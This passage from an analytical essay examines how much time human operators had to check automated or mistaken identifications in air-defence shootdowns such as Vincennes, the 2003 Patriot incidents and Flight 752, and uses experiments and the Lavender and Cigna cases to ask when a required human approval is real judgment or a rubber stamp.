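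Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because nobody had detected radar signals from the supposed fighter. At about 380 knots, the airliner took just over a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles to 10. It climbed throughout, as airliners do after takeoff, but the reports that reached Rogers became more alarming. The crew had time to correct the mistake during the delay, but they became more certain that the plane was a fighter.

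They had already tried several checks. The military IFF code was the main reason for believing the aircraft was a fighter, and it probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment didn't automatically move its IFF queries with the aircraft, so it kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. A second operator queried the airliner again and received only the type of code that civilian aircraft use. That reply was correct but inconclusive, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used that type too.

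*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a summary by the Navy's chief historian, describes another check that failed. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor didn't find it. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The crew also sent repeated radio warnings. The investigators counted nine from Vincennes, Cox counts ten, and the defense secretary spoke of twelve in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The pilot was probably talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies, in which case the later unanswered calls gave the crew no more information than the first. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, only one warning, which another ship sent about 40 s before the launch, was too clear for the pilot to think it was meant for someone else.

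By the earlier estimate, a crew needs 26 to 83 s for a full set of checks. Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds, which would have been enough to run even the slowest set twice if the crew had been dealing with only one contact and no gun battle. The crew queried the IFF, looked up the schedule and called the pilot, but each check either failed or gave an ambiguous answer.

### The false report of a descent

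In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending, but the tapes show that it never did. The small readout at each console showed the aircraft's height, but the large screens in front of Rogers couldn't. Rogers didn't normally use his own readout and relied on his air defense adviser, who passed on the report without checking it.

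Two glances at the altitude readout 10 s apart would have shown whether the airliner was climbing or descending. Between 16 and 12 miles, its recorded altitude rose from 11,230 to 12,370 feet in about 38 s, or roughly 300 feet every 10 s. The coordinator was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, or about 1,050 feet every 10 s at that speed. Even one glance would have raised doubts, because the aircraft was already higher than the 11,000 feet from which it had supposedly begun to descend.

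Reading a track takes 4 to 7 s by the earlier estimate, so the adviser had time for this check even if he started when the first false report came in. Crist similarly said that a quick look at the readout would have shown the adviser that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he considered reliable.

The ship's tapes didn't preserve what Rogers and his adviser did at their consoles, so we can't tell how long either man looked at the aircraft's height, or whether he looked at all. We can't work it out from the crew's memories either. Several remembered a height of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but the tapes show that the aircraft didn't fall to that height until 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

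The cause of the false report is also uncertain. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The investigators also considered whether he had confused distance with height, since the distance really was falling.

Cox gives another explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computers had given the old number to a US Navy jet descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about track 4474 and received a correct answer about the jet instead of the airliner. The tapes show that one console operator selected this distant track for 5 s at about 06:52. If Cox is right, some of the crew did check, but checked the wrong contact.

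The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have settled the issue and said that a crew in battle couldn't double-check everything. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computer data, but judged the decision prudent given what Rogers had been told. The report came late, made an attack seem much more likely, and was unusually easy to check, though Crowe is right that nobody can verify every report within seven minutes.

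### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and exchanged radar data with Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. In a 1992 interview for the U.S. Naval Institute article, he recalled asking about its height, speed and radar emissions, and whether it had answered the radio. He then had the crew aim a fire-control radar at it, because Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when this happened. The aircraft kept going. Carlson checked its height again, saw that it had climbed and decided it wasn't a threat.

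Rogers's crew had also aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft but interpreted the result differently. His air defense adviser thought the aircraft had turned toward the other US frigate in response. An airliner normally can't detect such a radar, so the crew should have expected no reaction from one.

Carlson made the right engagement decision without correcting the identification. Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but Carlson recalled thinking it was a harmless F-14. Some of his crew had worked out from its IFF code that it was a flight carrying pilgrims. They testified that they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the shootdown.

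Carlson heard at about 06:51, roughly three minutes before the launch, that Vincennes intended to fire. He went through the evidence again and still saw no threat. He then wondered whether Rogers's more advanced ship had information he lacked, and said nothing. A short objection would have taken only a few seconds. Carlson later said he shared some responsibility because he hadn't asked Rogers to reconsider.

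The admiral in command approved the engagement and told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. His approval didn't add a check either, because he had no live data from the ship and couldn't test the claim that the aircraft was an F-14.

The two ships had about the same number of minutes, but their situations were otherwise quite different. Sides wasn't in a gun battle, and the aircraft was going to pass it rather than fly over it. Carlson gave his account years later, as a public critic of Rogers, although Fogarty's report confirms that he considered the aircraft harmless. One of his reasons was that he knew of no F-14 that had ever attacked a ship, which was risky because this one could have been the first. The comparison shows that a captain could reach the right decision from much the same data in the time available, but not that Carlson would have done so on Rogers's ship.

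The U.S. Naval Institute article also argues that Rogers caused much of the time pressure himself by chasing the gunboats at top speed for half an hour and entering Iranian waters. The airliner took about 95 s to fly each 10 miles between the airport and the ship, so a captain can gain or lose more time by choosing where to sail than an operator could gain by reading a screen faster.

### The Tornado and the missing minute

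US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew, believing it was coming straight at them, fired and killed both airmen.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Policy papers have said less than ten seconds, but the Ministry's summary of the British inquiry is the better source because the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* discusses the shootdown at length but gives no decision time. It quotes an American general who described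 the operators' job as a day of boredom followed by "one minute of panic", but he wasn't giving a measurement.

Bode and Watts repeat the British figure, but also write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an engagement. They take the second figure from a CBS News report. Both could be right if they measure different things, such as the time until a supposed missile arrives and the time before the computer fires in automatic mode. Wherever the ten-second figure comes from, it shouldn't be used as the time the Tornado crew had.

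The summary doesn't describe how the battery crew spent their minute, but it lists what they could check. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The missing reply was weak verification because the computer had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile, so an operator who noticed it gained no new evidence.

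Allied aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The British board thought this made the accident more likely. Loading the code may not have changed the outcome, since the most likely fault was a power failure, which could have stopped both codes from being transmitted.

Better evidence existed elsewhere, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought that such a picture would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, and a minute would have been long enough to look at it.

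Waiting would probably have helped too. The Tornado had just begun to descend toward its base, and for a while its path resembled that of a missile. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. According to the board, if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have changed the classification as the aircraft's path changed. The board did not say how long this would have taken.

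The crew had strong reasons to fire early. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their rules and believed they were acting in self-defense, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the contact had been a real missile, every second of delay would have put the crew in more danger.

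### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Hawley explains that batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

This arrangement failed on 2 April. A battery reported a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either didn't know that his order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. The pause was supposed to give people time to judge, but bringing the launchers to ready ended it without requiring anyone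 to confirm that they had done so.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires the operator to explicitly agree to each engagement, according to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley.

The crew that fired on the F/A-18 also seemed to have confirmation from a second source. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database summarizing Central Command's findings, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which also labeled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake.

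Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a missile track where there was none, and the Patriot's seeker then found the jet nearby. In both accounts, the second battery's report was less reassuring than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. Suppose, for illustration, that each battery wrongly reports a missile in 1 case in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 1 case in 10,000. If half of each battery's errors come from a cause that affects both, they are wrong together in at least 1 case in 200.

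Neither account gives the number of seconds between the first report and the launch. An Army board found enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. He may be right about the reprimand, but without the timings nobody can tell whether the officer could have noticed the evidence and acted on it before the missile arrived.

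### Flight 752 and the ten-second claim

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The commander responsible for the unit said its operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts repeat the claim that the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data.

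The claim came from the organization whose operator had fired, which had an interest in making the window look short. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the Iranian account. The operator reportedly tried to ask his superiors for permission but couldn't reach them because of jamming or heavy radio traffic. In the earlier estimate, a short question and answer between colleagues took 10 to 19 s. So either the attempt to call was very brief, or the ten seconds began after it failed, or the operator had longer than ten seconds. The account that Bode and Watts quote doesn't give the times needed to settle this, which are when the contact appeared, when the operator tried to call and when the first missile left.

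Their report also includes a figure for the Tor-M1, the weapon the unit used, which can reportedly fire as little as eight seconds after it identifies a target. This figure is easy to confuse with the one above, but it is the equipment's fastest time, and an operator who has longer doesn't have to fire that quickly.

The ten seconds could be a fair estimate of the time the operator thought he had. A cruise missile flying at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, so an operator who sees one late has little time. But flight 752 posed no threat, and the only deadline came from the mistaken belief that it was a missile. Bode and Watts cite an expert who thought the aircraft's speed, height and position in a civil air corridor should have been enough to identify it, even without a transponder signal. Under the assumptions used earlier, a radar that updates every second takes about ten seconds to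 show that an aircraft is climbing at 20 m/s, but the operator could have read its current height and speed much sooner.

The unit also seems to have lacked a full picture of the air traffic over Iran, much like the Tornado's attackers. In a third case that Bode and Watts describe, the launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 was apparently operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. In all three cases, the people who fired lacked evidence that could have shown them their mistake. More time would have helped only if they could have used it to get that evidence.

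### Two launches from USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second missed. The battle watch captain, a senior officer supervising the watch, gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes afterward. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

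The minute between the launches limited how much the crew could have learned from the first engagement. In that time, someone would have had to realize that the first target was friendly, connect this to the second contact and say so. The minute does not measure how long the crew had to identify either aircraft, because each had its own history on the radar before the ship fired.

An order of a few words takes 2 or 3 s to give, so speaking and pressing buttons can't explain the five-minute delay. The battle watch captain must have needed the time for something else, perhaps to find out what had happened or to accept that the ship had made a mistake. The delay matters for any system that relies on a human on the loop to intervene, because a person with the power to stop further launches didn't use it for several minutes.

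### Whether shorter windows went with more errors

| Engagement | What the decision-maker took the contact for | Recorded or claimed time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Gloucester, 1991 | Missile | Under 50 s from detection to launch | Correctly fired |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Attacking F-14 | 3 min 40 s from the captain's first awareness to his decision | Destroyed an airliner |
| USS Sides, 1988 | Harmless F-14 | Several minutes | Correctly held fire |
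| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | About 1 min to decide | Destroyed a friendly jet |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | No published figure found | Destroyed a friendly jet |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | About 10 s, by Iran's account | Destroyed an airliner |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | Two launches within about 1 min | Destroyed one friendly jet |

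The table shows no clear link between time and error. The crew with the most time before firing made one of the worst mistakes, and a crew with less than a minute was right. But the times don't measure the same thing, and seven engagements would be far too few to reveal a pattern even if they did.

In all five mistaken engagements, the crew based its deadline for firing on the wrong identification. Rogers thought he had to fire before an F-14 came close enough to attack, and the Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit their radar. The airliners and friendly jets would have flown past if the crews had waited. A crew that misidentifies a contact early may therefore also leave itself less time to discover the mistake.

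The choice of cases is a larger problem. Investigators study shootdowns because something went wrong, but usually nobody writes a report when a crew correctly leaves an airliner alone. This can hide a real effect of time. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews make 10,000 decisions with several minutes available and get 0.1 percent wrong, and make 100 decisions with a few seconds available and get 5 percent wrong. Investigators would then have ten unhurried mistakes to study and five hurried ones. Someone who read only their reports might conclude that haste was the smaller problem, although each hurried decision was 50 times as likely to be wrong.

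The Vincennes investigation gives some idea of how many decisions go unstudied. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Of the aircraft challenged, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The investigators mention no shootdown among these encounters, so the crews presumably held fire in all or nearly all of them. The report gives only totals for these encounters, but it reconstructs flight 655 almost second by second. It therefore doesn't show whether crews that held fire had more time, checked more evidence or met aircraft that turned away sooner.

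Those figures also help explain what Rogers's crew expected. Only about 1 challenge in 75 had involved an airliner, so the aircraft that US ships challenged were usually military. But more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week and most drew no challenge, so past challenges were a poor guide to how often airliners flew nearby.

The Patriot record has the same gap. Armed Forces Journal counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in 2003. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 2 to 52 percent, even if we treat them as a random sample. The share also leaves out every contact at which the crews didn't fire. A reporter who traveled with Patriot batteries, quoted by Bode and Watts, said that operators saw friendly aircraft labeled as missiles,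 and missile tracks where nothing existed. Some of these false tracks must have ended without a launch, but we don't know how many, or how long the operators took to reject them.

Close calls are somewhat easier to find when they have dramatic results. Three days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. An ordinary decision to hold fire rarely attracts that much attention. The encounter discussed earlier, in which Iranian fighters circled a US cruiser, is an exception because Klein's team happened to interview the people involved.

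Even a correct decision not to fire can carry risks that a record of shootdowns wouldn't include. In June 1988, a US frigate repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The ship's crew verified whom they were talking to and didn't fire, but the turn they directed the pilot to make brought the aircraft dangerously close to another airliner.

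## When a required confirmation stops being a judgment

The admiral who approved the attack on Flight 655 had no live data about the aircraft, so he would probably have given the same answer whether it was a fighter or an airliner. His approval was therefore a reflexive confirmation of the aircraft's identity, even if he thought hard about everything else.

### Would different evidence have changed the answer?

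The same question works for any approval. Would the operator have rejected the same recommendation if the evidence had shown it to be wrong? If so, the approval was a judgment, and if not, it was reflexive. The imagined evidence has to differ enough to matter, since a sensible operator wouldn't change the answer because a missile was flying 10 m higher.

A reflexive approval is often correct. If a machine is right 95 percent of the time, so is an operator who approves everything it recommends. A careful operator can also approve an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

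Nobody can replay a real engagement with different evidence, but instructors can insert wrong recommendations into drills and count two things: the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and the share of right ones that the operator accepts. Both are necessary, because an operator who rejects one recommendation in ten at random will catch some errors without judging anything. A simple score combines them:

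discrimination = share of wrong recommendations rejected − share of right recommendations rejected

The score is 0 for someone who approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. Even a few planted errors are informative, because an operator who normally catches half of all errors would miss five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The main weakness of such drills is that people may look harder when they expect a test.

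Review time is a useful third measure because it can show that an approval was reflexive. By the earlier estimate, reading a track's course, speed and height takes 4 to 7 s. If an operator first sees a contact when the recommendation appears and approves it 2 s later, the contact's height can't have affected the answer. A long review doesn't show that the operator made a judgment, because they may have spent the time looking at something else. The clock should start when the evidence reaches the operator, which may be well before the machine recommends firing.

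### An example with 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, 50 of them mistakenly. One person reviews all 1,000, spending 2, 10 or 60 seconds on each. The rates in the table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off.

| | 2 s each | 10 s each | 60 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | 2 (4%) | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
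| Right recommendations accepted (of 950) | 931 (98%) | 912 (96%) | 931 (98%) |
| Discrimination | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Total approved | 979 | 942 | 941 |
| Wrong attacks | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| Total review time | 33 min | 2 h 47 min | 16 h 40 min |

With 2 s per case, the reviewer rejects 4 percent of the wrong recommendations and 2 percent of the right ones, so the reviewer's decisions barely depend on the evidence. With 60 s per case, the decisions depend heavily on the evidence.

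A reviewer who takes 10 s approves 94.2 percent of recommendations and one who takes 60 s approves 94.1 percent, yet the faster reviewer approves three times as many wrong attacks. A perfect reviewer would approve 95 percent. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high approval rate whether operators are rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations.

The extra review time needed to prevent each wrong attack also rises as reviews get longer. Going from 2 to 10 s prevents 18 wrong attacks, at about 7 minutes of extra review for each one. Going from 10 to 60 s prevents 20 more, at about 42 minutes each. An organization that reviews lists of targets can hire more reviewers to do the extra work, but more staff wouldn't give a ship's crew more time before a missile arrives.

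### When the recommendation is wrong

In a 1990 air defense experiment, Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage simulated aircraft with help from an imperfect computer. Some people received information about the target's status, and others a recommended identification. The computer's mistakes did more harm when it recommended an identification.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe this result and a more realistic experiment that Parasuraman ran with Rovira and McGarry. Participants saw a map of a battlefield with enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. The researchers compared four kinds of help:

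- a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units
- a list of all pairings in order of priority
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

The last three give a recommendation, while with the plain list the user makes the comparison. The recommendations were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

When the computer was right, all four kinds of help made decisions more accurate, and recommending a single best choice helped most. Recommendations also made people faster. When the computer was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list.

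Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that people with a plain list keep weighing the options themselves, while a recommendation replaces that work and can hide the underlying data. But accuracy also fell with the ranked list, which left every option on the screen, so hidden data can't be the whole explanation. Seeing a ranking seems to have been enough to stop some people from ranking the options themselves.

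The experiment compared kinds of advice rather than amounts of time, and Parasuraman and colleagues give no time limit for the task, so we can't work out from it how many seconds people needed to catch the errors. It does show that what the machine displays can make a crew more or less likely to accept a mistake, even when the time available stays the same.

A pointer can have a similar effect to a recommendation. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 people search a room of 48 objects while wearing a headset that could show where the target was. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials. The most effective type of cue was also the one that people most often followed without examining the object.

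In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a cue that was always right cut the average search time from 10 s to 5 s. The researchers calculated that about 4.6 s of the time went on responding, which included confirming that the object was the right one. A perfect cue thus eliminates nearly all of the search but hardly any of the confirmation. Someone who responds within a second of seeing the cue has probably skipped the confirmation.

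### How much of the problem is hurry

People who have less time to look make more mistakes of their own. It is less clear whether they also accept more of a machine's mistakes.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 s. Without time pressure, people usually take 5 or 6 s to compare two faces. Each participant said whether the photos showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and the researchers told participants so.

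| Viewing time | Changed their answer after seeing the system's | Fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 s | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 s | 14.8% | 31% |

The right-hand column gives the fall in accuracy as a share of people's accuracy before they saw the system's wrong answer. People relied on the system more when they had less time, partly because their first answers were worse and so disagreed with the system's more often. The system's wrong answers also seemed to reduce accuracy more at 2 and 5 s than at 10 s, but the difference could easily be chance, because the system made only two errors in each condition.

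The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well participants could tell when the system was right. When it contradicted them, they gave way about half the time if it was right and about 40 percent of the time if it was wrong. Their own confidence made more difference than whether the system was right. When the system was wrong, they changed their answer in 33 percent of the trials where they had been guessing and 7 percent of those where they had felt sure.

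Medical specialists show a related pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7 percent of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate.

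The time limit didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for a genetic test. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent and the AI's is 40. An unhurried expert might settle on 28 and a hurried one on 35. Each answer would count as one error, but the hurried expert's is much closer to the AI's. An engagement decision is either yes or no, so we can't tell from this whether hurried operators would approve more wrong attacks or only feel surer about the same ones.

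Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy dropped from 90 to 84 percent under high time pressure. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid (86 percent) than without one (88 percent), so the aid didn't make up for the lost time.

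More time doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Participants in *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* had up to 20 s to decide whether to fire at armed robots or drones, with instructions from a person, a robot or a computer voice. Although the researchers warned them that the instructions might be wrong, participants were less accurate when the computer gave the instructions. Inexperienced participants, by contrast, ignored all the instructions, including the correct ones.

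*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to air defense. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 s to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

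In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, wrong AI advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the public. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

These percentages probably overstate how well people did. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people who were initially right. People who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to change, and they seem to be counted as not having followed the advice. A weapon operator who independently makes the same mistake as the machine would also approve the attack, so drills should count those cases as missed errors.

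The researchers also report that people rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure seems to have the same flaw of counting people as having rejected advice that their first answer already matched.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of time either, because the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft and the results don't compare 7 s with 10 s.

### Workload, trust and rare errors

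Hurried operators are often also busy, and each condition can cause errors on its own. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking a list of targets. Occasionally, a message with an audible alert removed a target from the list. In the session with few changes of plan, one person attacked a target that a message had removed. In the busy session, this happened seven times. The busy session had more chances to make the mistake, roughly three per person instead of two, but that can't explain a sevenfold increase. The correct information had arrived in time, but people either missed it or failed to connect it with what they were doing.

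Trust can change people's answers even when time and workload stay the same. Kahn and colleagues told cadets that some advisers had been extensively tested and others were still in training. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the supposedly tested advisers, although the advice was no more accurate. That was a sensible response to what they had been told. The danger for a weapon crew is that a system can pass extensive testing and then meet conditions the tests didn't cover, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

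People also defer more to a machine that is seldom wrong. In the battlefield experiment, wrong recommendations did more harm when the computer was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. Operators of good systems see even fewer errors. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 20 a day, the operator sees a wrong one about every 50 working days.

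An operator may defer to such a machine for good reason rather than out of laziness. The 60 s reviewer from the earlier example rejects 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 2 percent of right ones. When 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer rejects 59, and 40 of those rejections (68 percent) are justified. When only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer still rejects about 20 right recommendations and catches 0.8 wrong ones on average, so only about 4 percent of the rejections are justified. An operator who learns this from experience will reasonably start to distrust their own doubts, and will then also approve the rare wrong recommendation to attack an airliner.

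In the face-matching experiment, people's accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent with the system's help, but the system alone would have scored 92 percent. The reviewers caught some of its mistakes but overturned more of its correct answers.

This is an argument for treating an operator's doubt as a reason to check rather than as final. If a doubtful operator can get a second, independent piece of evidence, such as a reply by radio, the 20 false alarms cause delays instead of letting missiles through. But the crew may not have enough seconds to get that evidence.

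### Twenty seconds per target

The most discussed case of fast human review comes from Gaza, where no incoming missile limited the time for review. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses the claims. One unnamed source said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

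If this account is accurate, the approvals were reflexive about almost everything that mattered. The decision depended on one piece of evidence, the person's sex, so the reviewer would have rejected a woman but approved a man with no connection to any militant group. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are errors and five of those 100 are women (the five is an invented figure), the check catches five errors and misses 95. Spending 60 s confirming that a voice on a recording is male would do no better, whereas 20 s might be enough to notice an obvious contradiction in a file. The main fault in the reported procedure is what the reviewer looked for, although properly examining whether someone is a militant would surely take much longer than 20 s.

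The Israeli military rejected this description in 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on it. Records of review times and rejections would help settle the question, but neither account includes them.

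Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong to say operators had only seconds to decide. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they emphasize the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. This doesn't fully answer the source, who described how long they personally took rather than a limit built into the system. But it shows that the commander's role also matters. If a commander decides in advance to accept a 10 percent error rate, a reviewer who approves every name is only carrying out that decision.

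The reported time pressure came from within the organization. Another source, in the magazines' earlier reporting on target production, said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced and that there was no time to study each one. A reviewer with 100 files and an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each file, but spending 20 seconds on each would take only 33 minutes of that shift. Commanders can lengthen this kind of review by adding staff or approving fewer targets. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice violated the legal duty to take precautions before an attack. If the reports are true, their argument is stronger because commanders could have allowed more time.

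### 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

Reviews at one American health insurer were even shorter. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 s on each. A computer first flagged claims in which the diagnosis and the test or treatment didn't match Cigna's list. A doctor then signed the refusals, reportedly in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 s to submit 50.

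At a normal reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a person can read five words in 1.2 s. Nobody can read a patient's medical record in that time, so nothing in the record could have changed the answer. The 1.2 s is an average, so if a doctor studied a few claims for minutes and signed the rest in bulk, most claims got even less time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care.

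Part of this defense is reasonable. If a refusal follows automatically from two billing codes, a doctor may have nothing left to judge, because whoever wrote the list already made the decision. A ship's crew similarly relies on identification rules that other people set beforehand. But if the doctor has nothing to judge, the signature isn't a second check on the computer, and an insurer shouldn't present it as one. The same applies to an operator who approves whatever a weapon's rules select.

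### Approving and vetoing

The target reviewers and the doctors had to act before anything happened, whereas a machine with an operator on the loop proceeds unless the operator intervenes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes this as a difference in kind, because a person on the loop can only correct a result that the machine would otherwise produce alone. The paper adds that routine approval provides no oversight.

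To veto an attack, an operator has to notice the machine's error unprompted, decide to intervene, and act in time. An operator whose approval is required also has to recognize the error, but the request draws attention to the contact.

The difference is greatest for contacts the operator never gets to. In an invented example, an operator has time to consider 60 percent of the machine's recommendations. Of those, the operator rejects 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones.

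| | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Right attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The machine waits for approval | 18% | 57% |
| The machine fires unless vetoed | 58% | 97% |
| The operator must approve, but approves unread cases too | 58% | 97% |

The first two rows quantify the trade-off described earlier between preventing mistaken attacks and stopping real missiles. In the bottom row, the operator approves every contact they haven't had time to consider, and the result is the same as in a veto system. A weapon can therefore formally have a human in the loop but behave as though the human were on the loop.

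Fear of blame may also discourage vetoes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Letting a machine fire requires no action, but an operator who stops it has made a visible choice and may have to answer for it if the ship is damaged. Amoroso and colleagues point out that people who override a system take the blame if that goes wrong, but can blame the machine if they follow it. This incentive to follow the system affects approvals too.

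Vetoes are also harder to study afterward. An approval is recorded with a time, so an investigator can check whether the operator had long enough to read the evidence. When an operator doesn't veto an attack, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the operator checked the contact and agreed or was looking at a different screen. Instructors can still test operators by planting errors in drills, because they know which attacks the operators should have stopped.

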